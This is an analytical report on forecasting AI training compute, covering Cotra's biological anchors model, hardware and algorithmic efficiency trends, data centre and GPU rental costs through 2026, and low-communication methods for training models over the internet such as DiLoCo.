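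Unlike Moravec and Kurzweil, Cotra estimated the computing needed to train a mind, using six comparisons with biology, or "anchors". Epoch AI's 2022 summary, *Grokking Bioanchors*, gives the median requirement and the weight for each anchor. All the requirements assume 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a human brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
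| Neural network, short horizon | a brain-sized model that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | feedback after days to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | all the computing done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

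The last 10 percent of the weight covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

The horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. The effect of a change shows almost at once in a model that predicts the next word, but might take months to show in a model that runs a company. If the horizon is a thousand times longer, training takes a thousand times as much compute. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

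The lifetime anchor comes closest to Moravec's approach. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives Cotra's range for the brain as 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in 32 years, far below the median in the table. Cotra raised the requirement partly because engineers' first versions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. A low requirement would also have implied that a training run the size of AlphaStar's, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had a good chance of transforming the economy.

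She then estimated what developers could afford, starting from 2025:

| Input | Cotra's assumption |
|---|---|
| Operations per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10^17 FLOP |
| Time for the cost of an operation to halve | 2.5 years |
| Ceiling on operations per dollar | 10^24 FLOP |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion |
| Doubling time of that cost after 2025 | 2 years |
| Limit on spending | 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which grows 3% a year |
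| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3 years |
| Limit on the gain from algorithms | one to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor |

The figures for operations per dollar already allow for hardware utilisation of about one-third. The 2.5-year halving time was a compromise, because Cotra thought that price-performance had doubled only every three or four years between 2008 and 2018 but much faster before about 2005. Epoch AI's 2022 GPU study later found a doubling time of almost exactly 2.5 years.

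The next table projects these inputs forward. It assumes that better algorithms halve the compute needed every 2.5 years from 2020, and it omits the limit on their gains. The last column shows how much compute would be equally useful with 2020 algorithms.

| Year | Largest affordable run | FLOP per dollar | Training compute (FLOP) | Equivalent with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
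| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6 × 10^18 | 9 × 10^27 | 1.4 × 10^29 |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 2.6 × 10^19 | 4.6 × 10^30 | 1.2 × 10^33 |
| 2050 | $515 billion | 4.1 × 10^20 | 2.1 × 10^32 | 9 × 10^35 |

Spending reaches 1 percent of GDP in about 2042. After that it grows only as fast as the economy, and nearly all further progress comes from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. In this simplified version, the medium-horizon requirement becomes affordable in about 2044. Cotra's own dates are later because she limited the gains from algorithms and let each trend level off gradually.

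Ajeya Cotra's full model gave transformative AI an 8 percent chance of arriving before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She thought the model overstated the chance of a very early arrival because it ignored obstacles such as regulation. She also thought it understated the chance of arrival by the later dates, since researchers would probably have found other routes to transformative AI by then.

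In 2022, Cotra reviewed these estimates in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* and moved her median to 2040. The last column of the table above grows about 700-fold between 2040 and 2050, so moving the date ten years earlier is equivalent to cutting the requirement by nearly three orders of magnitude. That is a large change, but small compared with the 13 orders of magnitude between her lowest and highest anchors.

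In 2022, Epoch AI's researchers made simpler projections by extending the overall growth in training compute, which had doubled about every six months since 2010, without separating cheaper hardware from bigger budgets. This avoids estimating two uncertain trends, but it does not show how much of the growth depends on spending that must eventually level off.

### Does the price of an operation drive progress?

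Critics objected that developers also need researchers, experiments and a way to give a model useful feedback, none of which gets cheaper when chips do. Supporters of Cotra's approach replied that it only requires compute to be the scarcest input, and that a company that can pay a billion dollars for one training run can usually pay for the staff as well. Epoch AI adds that many of the methods behind AI's success after 2012 were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to use them.

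This is a good argument for forecasting compute, but a weaker one for basing those forecasts on its price. Falling prices accounted for only a small part of the growth in training compute between 2012 and 2018. They matter more in Cotra's model because its forecast continues for decades after spending levels off.

Better algorithms complicate the forecast further, because they let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. Forecasters allow for this with a measure called effective compute:

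effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference year

If an algorithm from 2024 needs a tenth of the compute that one from 2022 needed for the same result, a run of 10^25 FLOP in 2024 counts as 10^26 FLOP of effective compute in 2022 terms. Tom Davidson used effective compute as the basis of a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy on how quickly AI might go from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them.

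Better hardware and better algorithms have both made image recognition programs cheaper to train. Pilz and colleagues report that the cost of training one to label images with 93 percent accuracy fell 200-fold, from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Hardware price-performance doubled about every two years, which accounts for a factor of four. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed every nine months, which gives a factor of 40 over four years. Together these factors give a 160-fold fall, close to the actual one and mostly due to algorithms.

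Cotra used a much slower rate. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers can improve performance on a narrow, well-defined test more easily than general ability. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

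### Extending a line without a mechanism

A price trend doesn't explain why prices fell, so it can't show when they will stop falling. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* objects that a 2.5-year halving time is too optimistic over 50 years. At that rate, the cost of an operation would halve 20 times, falling about a millionfold. The blogger Nostalgebraist went further and called Cotra's model little more than a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's law would continue.

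Cotra did give reasons for expecting prices to keep falling. Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* sets out how she thought hardware might improve over about 20 years:

| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for AI, with lower precision and faster links | 6 |
| Chip makers spread development costs over more years | 2 |
| Buyers keep each chip longer | 2 |
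| Larger production runs and more specialised, optimised designs | 2 |

The factors multiply to 144, which corresponds to a doubling every 2.8 years. The last three could help even if chips stopped getting faster, since a stable design is cheaper to produce and stays useful for longer. But each factor is a judgement, and most of them can happen only once, so they support the trend for about two decades but not for five.

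A slower price trend would change Cotra's dates less than this criticism suggests. If the cost of an operation halved only every 4.4 years after 2025, a dollar in 2050 would buy about 50 times as much as in 2025, instead of 1,000 times. Training runs would then reach, in about 2056, the effective compute that the simplified table shows for 2050.

The rate of algorithmic progress matters much more. If algorithms had become three times as efficient every year from 2020, the level shown for 2050 would arrive in about 2034. Marius Hobbhahn, who also worked on Epoch AI's GPU studies, criticised Cotra for using single values for the price and algorithm trends instead of a range for each, which made her overall uncertainty look smaller than it was.

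Davidson tried to model what drives these trends. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a summary of his work, contrasts his model with the steady exponential trends in Cotra's. In his model, investment and research effort improve hardware and algorithms, and AI speeds up both once it can do part of the research. Growth can then accelerate or run into limits. The drawback is that his model needs more inputs, such as the share of research that AI can already do, for which there is little data.

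### Forecasts for 2025 compared with the outcome

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a language model released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train, according to Crox. Its training compute is less certain, but past growth roughly indicates how much the largest runs used at that time. Google's PaLM used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022, and Crox reports that training compute has since grown four- to fivefold a year. Three years of growth at that rate gives 1.6 to 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

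| Forecast or trend | Year made | Cost of the largest run | Training compute in 2025 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling, extended | 2018 | not given | 1.5 × 10^31 |
| Cotra | 2020 | $1 billion in 2025 | 4 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI's six-month doubling, extended from PaLM | 2022 | not given | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Tournament superforecasters, median | 2022 | $35 million by the end of 2024 | not given |
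| Outcome, estimated | | about $400 million | 1.6–3.1 × 10^26 |

Extended to 2025, OpenAI's trend overshot by about five orders of magnitude. A training run of the size it predicted would have cost $37 trillion at Cotra's price for that year. This extension goes beyond OpenAI's claim, which was only that the trend might last several more years, but the trend failed over those years too.

The superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, made the opposite mistake. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with their answers in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which closed in October 2022. Even their most aggressive forecast of spending in 2024 was $70 million. GPT-4, released five months after the tournament closed, cost about $40 million to train, by the estimate of Cottier and colleagues. The superforecasters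 also expected spending to double only about every eight years after 2024.

Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was about 2.5 times too high, and her compute forecast was probably too high by a similar factor or less. She did well because she expected spending to rise rapidly between 2020 and 2025, at a time when the largest runs still cost only a few million dollars.

Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress was much worse. *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, reports that she expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by about 30 percent a year, while Epoch AI's estimate is 200 percent, a tripling each year. With physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. The article compares this with an expected 3.6-fold, but that figure appears to be an error, because Cotra's rates for spending, prices and algorithms after 2025 multiply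 to about 2.4-fold a year. Crox gives 2.5-fold for Davidson's original model.

The retrospective also credits the new growth rates with moving Davidson's forecast of full automation to 2030, but by Crox's account, faster growth in compute and algorithms moved it only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from his assumption that AI systems could already do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks in 2024, which he admits is hard to support with data.

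Cotra forecast that spending would grow more slowly after 2025, and the good match in 2025 doesn't test that forecast. She expected the cost of the largest run to rise by about 41 percent a year from $1 billion. If the cost instead kept growing 2.5-fold a year from $400 million, it would overtake her forecast by about the end of 2026. Developers have room to spend more on a single run, since $400 million was only about 6 percent of the $7 billion OpenAI spent on computing in 2024.

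## What AI chips and AI data centres cost

A dollar spent on AI chips bought, on average, two and a half times as much computing power at the end of 2025 as at the start of 2023. But renting those chips became more expensive in 2026. A forecast would therefore show computing getting cheaper if it used purchase prices, but more expensive if it used 2026 rents.

### What a dollar of chips buys

Epoch AI adds up the peak speed of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and divides the total by what buyers paid for them, so chips that sell in larger numbers count for more. The series covers 24 kinds of chip and uses constant 2025 dollars. It rises from 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 in the last quarter of 2025.

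A chip's bit-operation rate is its peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its rate is the same for both:

990 × 10^12 × 16 = 1,980 × 10^12 × 8 = 1.58 × 10^16 bit-operations per second.

At its 2025 price of $26,000, that comes to 6.1 × 10^11 per dollar. Switching to shorter numbers doesn't by itself raise this measure, so a change of precision partway through the series doesn't look like progress. However, a chip that is unusually fast in one format can get a score that a training run in another format won't match. If a chip isn't unusually fast in any one format, dividing by 16 gives its ordinary 16-bit speed. On that basis, the price of a gigaFLOP/s fell from about 2.9 cents to 1.1 cents.

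Epoch AI fits a growth rate of 49 percent a year to the 12 quarters, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. The first and last quarters alone give only 40 percent, because a 2.5-fold rise took 2.75 years. Recalculating the fit from the published quarterly data shows where the difference comes from:

| Quarter | Bit-operations per second per dollar | Fitted trend |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 5.6 × 10^11 | 4.3 × 10^11 |
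| 2024, second | 5.9 × 10^11 | 7.2 × 10^11 |
| 2024, fourth | 7.8 × 10^11 | 8.7 × 10^11 |
| 2025, fourth | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.3 × 10^12 |

The average barely changed until mid-2024 and then rose steeply, so a steady trend fitted to all the quarters starts well below the first quarter's value. The first quarter was also unusual because buyers spent less than $4 billion, and almost a third of that went to chips other than the H100 and the older A100. Those other chips offered more performance per dollar on average.

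Chips bought in 2024 gave 23 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91 percent more than those bought in 2024. Growth was not close to 49 percent in any calendar year. The jump in 2025 came when Nvidia's Blackwell generation replaced the H100. By the last quarter of that year, Blackwell chips accounted for 79 percent of spending.

A longer comparison gives the same rate. Performance per dollar rose 37-fold in the nine years between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and its GB300, or 49 percent a year. Speed rose about 80 percent a year and the price rose 21 percent a year after inflation. The exact match is partly luck, since the comparison uses only two chips, but it suggests that the recent trend isn't only the result of one good generation.

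### From chips to whole systems

A chip needs a server, a network and a building before it can be used to train a model. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses data on about 500 systems that started operating between 2019 and early 2025 and had at least 1 percent of the speed of the fastest system at the time. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, because companies often don't publish what they own. The paper's growth rates are based on the 57 systems that were among the ten fastest when they started operating.

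| Measure | Growth each year | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak speed | 2.5-fold | 2.4 to 2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Speed per chip | 1.6-fold | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9-fold | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| Power | 2.0-fold | 1.6 to 2.2 |

Dividing the growth in speed by the growth in cost gives the growth in performance per dollar:

2.5 / 1.9 = 1.32, or about 32 percent a year.

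At that rate it doubles every 2.5 years. The estimate is lower than Epoch AI's 49 percent for chips, largely because the dataset stops in March 2025, when few Blackwell systems were running.

The fastest system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. It had 200,000 Nvidia chips, needed about 300 megawatts of power and had a peak 16-bit performance of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Pilz and colleagues estimate that its hardware cost $7 billion, or 3.5 cents per gigaFLOP/s.

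They had to estimate the cost of most company systems with a formula:

hardware cost = chip price × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The first factor covers the rest of the server, the second covers the network between servers, and the third is a 15 percent discount for large buyers. Together they raise the cost to 1.7 times the price of the chips. Pilz and colleagues expect the result to be within a factor of three of the true cost in 90 percent of cases. The estimate for Colossus depends heavily on the chip price. At $28,000 per H100, the price Epoch AI uses for 2024, the formula gives $9.6 billion.

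Comparing individual systems can be much more misleading than fitting a trend. Summit, the government machine that led the dataset in 2019, cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars and had a 16-bit peak of about 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which works out to 5.7 cents per gigaFLOP/s. (A footnote in the paper gives ten times that speed, but this contradicts the paper's statement that Colossus was more than 50 times as fast as Summit.) From Summit to Colossus, performance per dollar rose by less than 10 percent a year, partly because Summit's owner reportedly paid little more than half the usual price for its GPUs, while the estimate for Colossus assumes a much smaller discount.

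The purchase price can also be used to check Ajeya Cotra's 2020 assumption that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025. At the end of 2025, a dollar bought chips with a 16-bit peak of about 88 gigaFLOP/s. Running at a third of peak for two years, they would perform 1.8 × 10^18 operations, or about 10^18 per dollar once the cost of servers and networks is included. Cotra's figure was therefore too low by a factor of about 2.5.

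### The largest sites in 2026

By late November 2026, Colossus was far smaller than the largest known site, Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 is also in Memphis and is owned by SpaceXAI, as the company is now called. The table gives computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. IT power is the power capacity available to the computers, excluding cooling.

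| Site | Owner | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

Colossus 2 has more than seven times the computing capacity that Colossus had 20 months earlier. That fits the trend Epoch AI reports, in which the record computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for power has doubled only every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, uses Amazon's own Trainium chips and has much less computing capacity per megawatt than the other sites, so ranking sites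 by power overstates its computing capacity.

These are outside estimates based on satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI says in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80 percent of the time.

The cost estimates are even weaker. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) puts New Carlisle at $39.3 billion and Abilene at $31.2 billion, including buildings. Both work out at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, as do a site with Google's chips, several with Nvidia's and one in China with Huawei's. Epoch AI apparently calculates cost from power, so these figures can't be used to tell which company's chips are cheaper. At the same rate, Colossus 2 would have cost about $47 billion.

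### The cost of one gigawatt

Using power to estimate cost has some justification. In the data from Pilz and colleagues, power and hardware cost both roughly doubled each year, so hardware cost per megawatt hardly changed, even as computing performance per megawatt kept growing.

Estimates of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre range from $30 billion to $44 billion. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* gives $30 billion, with $20 billion for chips and $10 billion for the facility. The brokerage Bernstein estimated $35 billion in 2025, according to Techflie (2025). An earlier estimate by Epoch AI was $44 billion, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else.

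The estimates differ partly because of what they count in a gigawatt. Epoch AI's $44 billion is for a gigawatt of server power, and a whole site needs 20 to 50 percent more power than its servers. Per gigawatt of total power, the cost would be $29 billion to $37 billion, a range that includes both of the other estimates.

The next table divides the $30 billion of computing hardware using the server and network ratios from Pilz and colleagues.

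| Item | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | $14.8 billion | 34% |
| Other parts of the servers | $9.5 billion | 22% |
| Networking between servers | $5.7 billion | 13% |
| Buildings, land, electrical and cooling equipment | $14.0 billion | 32% |

The server ratio comes from Nvidia's P100, V100 and A100, and may not hold for Blackwell chips, which Nvidia sells in complete racks. Still, the result is close to that of Bernstein, which attributed $13.7 billion, or 39 percent of its total, to GPUs and close to a third to mechanical and electrical systems. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, generators and turbines make up about 6 percent of the total, transformers 5 percent, and backup power supplies and cooling 4 percent each. Chips account for roughly a third of the cost, so a 10 percent cut in chip prices would make a new data centre only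 3 or 4 percent cheaper.

Calculating the price of a computing operation requires spreading construction cost over time. Epoch AI modelled a one-gigawatt site full of Nvidia's GB200 chips and found it would cost $8.5 billion a year to own and run. The model converts each purchase into an annual charge that repays the money with interest over the asset's life. This charge is 24 percent of the purchase price for servers and networks, and 13 percent for buildings, which last longer.

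Electricity is a small part of the bill. The model assumes that the computers use 71 percent of their rated power on average, that cooling and other losses add 14 percent, and that power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

10^6 kilowatts × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 = $590 million a year.

Electricity is 7 percent of the total, so even doubling its price would matter less than a change in how long the chips last. The annual cost would be about $13 billion if the cost of the computers were spread over three years, and $7 billion if it were spread over seven.

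If the site had as much computing power per megawatt as Abilene, ran 90 percent of the time and achieved 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, it would perform 1.4 × 10^28 operations a year, or 1.6 × 10^18 per dollar. A training run of 10^26 operations would then cost about $60 million, excluding staff and experiments. It would cost $93 million with the three-year lifetime and $50 million with the seven-year lifetime.

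### Margins and in-house chips

Epoch AI's price series uses what customers pay for Nvidia's chips, but for Google's and Amazon's chips it uses what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. The price of Nvidia's GB300 therefore includes Nvidia's profit margin, while the price of Google's TPU v6e includes only the manufacturing partner's. At these prices, the TPU v6e offers 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, about 2.5 times as much as the GB300.

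Nvidia's profit margin could account for most of the TPU's advantage over the GB300 in computing per dollar. Had Nvidia sold at break-even in the year to January 2024, its buyers would have got about 2.2 times as much computing per dollar. If its margin on the GB300 is similar, the TPU offers only about 15 percent more computing per dollar when both chips are priced at cost.

A company that designs its own chips avoids paying a chip seller's profit margin, but it has to pay for the design work. Google and Amazon can train models on their own cheaper chips, but an outside developer who rents them also pays the cloud company's profit. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 accounted for 5 percent of the spending in the series and 11 percent of the performance.

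If TPUs' share grows, average computing power per dollar will improve even if no individual chip does. That may already be happening. Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Those chips were equivalent to 2 million H100s and had twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. Google has also begun selling TPUs to other companies. Those sales will have a market price, which should make TPUs look less cheap.

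### The memory shortage

Epoch AI's price series ends just before the memory shortage of 2026, which the compilers of the TOP500 list blamed on the largest cloud companies. Price rises at Nebius, which rents out AI computers, are one sign of the shortage. From 1 October 2026 it raised prices by 41 percent for server memory, 25 percent for ordinary processors and 17 to 21 percent for Nvidia GPUs, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. One company's prices aren't enough to separate the effect of memory costs from that of strong demand for everything it rents, but its memory price rose about twice as much as its GPU prices.

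Higher memory prices probably have a modest direct effect on the cost of a data centre. Bernstein estimated that memory makers received 3 to 4 percent of the cost of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, or $1 billion to $1.2 billion. If they doubled their prices and everyone else passed on only the increase, the gigawatt would cost 3 to 4 percent more. A memory shortage can do more harm. Each AI chip needs its own fast memory, so a shortage limits how many chips manufacturers can finish, and buyers then compete for the available chips.

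### Rental prices rose in 2026

Until early 2026, the rent for an H100 was falling. It dropped from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026, according to figures from the research company SemiAnalysis cited by IntuitionLabs. A renter's dollar bought roughly 45 percent more H100 time each year, close to the rate at which new chips improved. Rents should fall this way in a well-supplied market, because nobody will pay more for an old chip than for the same amount of computing on a new one.

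Then rents turned upwards. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from the spring, describes surge pricing in the rental market. Price indexes from the data companies Ornn and Silicon Data, and Nebius's own list, all show increases later in the year:

| Chip | Period in 2026 | Change in hourly rent | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | January to August | from just under $2 to nearly $3 | Silicon Data |
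| H100 | January to late October | up 35% | Ornn |
| H200 | January to late October | up 160% | Ornn |
| B200 | January to August | from just under $5 to $5.50–5.80 | Silicon Data |
| B200 | January to late October | up 120% | Ornn |
| H100 | 1 October | from $3.85 to $4.50 | Nebius list price |
| B300 | 1 October | from $7.85 to $9.50 | Nebius list price |

The Silicon Data figures appear in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news article. The Ornn figures come from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the A100, a six-year-old design, cost more to rent in October than in January. Another Russian article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), reports that rents have risen since January by 143 percent for the H200 and 54 percent for the H100. These figures seem to mix two measures, since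 Asianet Newsable reports that rents were 9 to 143 percent above the level implied by steady depreciation over six years.

The size of the rise depends heavily on the index and the starting month. Ornn's prices for the H100 and B200 fell about 23 percent in the first quarter before recovering. Tunguz, an investor's blog, reports that the B200 rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. The B200 must have been about $3 on Ornn's index in January, when Silicon Data had it near $5. A rise measured from the March low would be much larger than one measured from January.

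Advertised prices are also higher than what customers pay. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Averages across several models can mislead too. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, finds that the median rent for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Much of that increase may reflect the arrival of expensive models such as the B200 and B300, which providers were not yet renting out in October 2024.

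Prices were still high at the end of November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300. These are "implied" prices, so they don't continue either of the earlier series, but they don't suggest a return to January's levels.

Rents were far above the cost of owning the hardware. In Epoch AI's data for Abilene, a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s. At the modelled $8.5 billion a year for a gigawatt, owning a B300 costs about $2 an hour, while renting one from Nebius costs $9.50. The rent also covers software and support, and customers on long contracts usually pay less than the list price. The gap is still much wider than the factor of two that Cottier and colleagues found between cloud prices and their own estimates of training costs. Computing may have kept getting cheaper for companies that own their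 data centres while renters paid more.

On Nebius's October price list, the B300, one of the newest chips, cost 2.1 times as much to rent as an H100 and provided only about 20 percent more computing per dollar.

Higher rents for old chips also support depreciating them over more years. If an A100 can still earn a good rent after six years, the annual cost of owning a chip is nearer to Epoch AI's estimate for a seven-year lifetime than to its estimate for a three-year one. Some analysts had argued that AI chips would be worth little after about three years, and a shorter lifetime would be more realistic if new supply caught up with demand and rents fell again.

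### The price of a capability

Users want correct answers or working programs, whose price can change very differently from the price of an operation. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured what it cost to reach a given score on three tests between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) by the lowest price per token any provider charged. They estimated how fast that cost fell for models that were the best value when released.

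The last two columns cover only open-weight models. Any company can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware.

| Test | Annual fall in price, all models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, after removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
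| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) | no estimate | no estimate |

The ranges in brackets are 90 percent intervals. The one for software repairs is so wide that prices may not have fallen at all.

To separate better hardware from better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues divided the open-weight results by 1.43, the annual gain in computing per dollar if costs fall 30 percent a year. But according to the title of their source, an Epoch AI article, performance per dollar improves by about 30 percent a year, which is a factor of only 1.3. Using 1.3 raises the remainder to about 3.6-fold, while Epoch AI's newer rate of 49 percent lowers it to 3.1-fold. Even the chip series' growth of about 78 percent a year during the study period leaves 2.6-fold, and providers were also still running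 models on older chips. The estimate of roughly threefold a year for algorithms therefore doesn't depend much on the hardware figure.

The estimate depends more on which models are counted. Among all open-weight models, including those that were poor value at release, the price of reaching a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year before any adjustment. The remainder after adjustment includes the effects of better training data and of training small models to imitate larger ones, as well as better algorithms in the narrow sense.

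If the number of operations per dollar grows by 49 percent a year, the price of an operation falls by about a third each year, while the price of a fixed level of performance falls by 80 to 90 percent. The first rate is the right one for a forecast of training compute in FLOP. Using the second and adding a term for better algorithms would count improvements in algorithms twice. The study also measures the cost of running models, which may not fall at the same rate as the cost of training them.

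Gundlach and colleagues find that running the top-scoring model on these tests became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, even as the price of a token fell. Newer models are often larger and write much longer chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price of a token falls to a tenth but a better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the better score costs ten times as much.

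## Training AI models over the internet

Several companies have trained AI models on computers in different places, connected over the internet instead of a data centre's network. The largest of these runs, Covenant-72B, used about 5 × 10^23 operations. That is more than twice SETI@home's likely lifetime total, but about a thousandth of the amount used to train the largest models of late 2025. Most of the machines in these runs were servers with data-centre GPUs, not home computers.

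### Why ordinary training needs a fast network

When several machines train a model together, each usually holds a full copy and works on different examples. At each step, every machine calculates a gradient, a list of proposed changes to the parameters. The machines have to average their gradients before the next step, or their copies will drift apart. A gradient has one number for each parameter, so it is as large as the model.

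A model with 10 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 20 gigabytes, or 1.6 × 10^11 bits. Sending that much data at 100 megabits per second takes

1.6 × 10^11 / 10^8 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

INTELLECT-1, a model of this size from the company Prime Intellect, was trained in roughly 93,000 steps, each taking about 23 seconds of computing. At 100 megabits per second, sending a gradient after every step would have taken almost five years. The usual way of averaging gradients sends about twice as much data, which would double the time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates 5,000 years for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, at a typical home upload speed.

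Gray's break-even rule misses this problem because it leaves out the time that expensive chips spend waiting. INTELLECT-1's servers would have done about a million operations for every byte sent, far above his threshold.

Unreliable machines are a further obstacle. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agora* that standard training software fixes the list of machines at the start. If one disconnects during an exchange, the whole job stops and has to restart from a saved copy.

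### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed letting each site train alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. The method, whose name stands for Distributed Low-Communication, repeats the following round:

1. Every site receives the same copy of the model and works on its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for H steps, typically 500, without contacting the others.
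3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
4. The sites average these differences: average change = (1/k) × sum of (old parameters − new parameters at each site), where k is the number of sites.
5. An "outer" optimiser uses the average to update the shared model. It also carries forward part of the direction of earlier updates, which worked better in tests than simply averaging the copies.

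With 500 steps between exchanges, the 27-minute transfer adds only about three seconds per step.

In the main experiment, eight workers used DiLoCo to train a model with 150 million parameters. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of computing and data. Lower perplexity means better text prediction, so DiLoCo did slightly better. Perplexity rose by only 2.9 percent when the workers exchanged updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50. The researchers tuned DiLoCo's outer optimiser but left the other training settings unchanged, which may have favoured DiLoCo. Their largest model had only 400 million parameters.

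Later results are less favourable. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study by Charles and colleagues in which training across eight sites instead of one did as much harm as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as many operations as a single data centre to train an equally good model. That extrapolates far beyond the tested range, but it suggests that adding many small contributors could be inefficient.

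Developers reduce traffic further by compressing each exchange. INTELLECT-1 exchanged changes every 100 steps and sent them as 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which cut traffic by a factor of 400. Covenant-72B used a method called SparseLoCo, which divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each. Each takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so the compression is

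(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) = 146-fold.

Exchanging changes only every 30 steps brings the total reduction in data sent to about 4,400-fold. Each machine keeps the changes it didn't send and adds most of their value to the next round's changes, so a small change that keeps recurring is eventually sent.

### The largest runs

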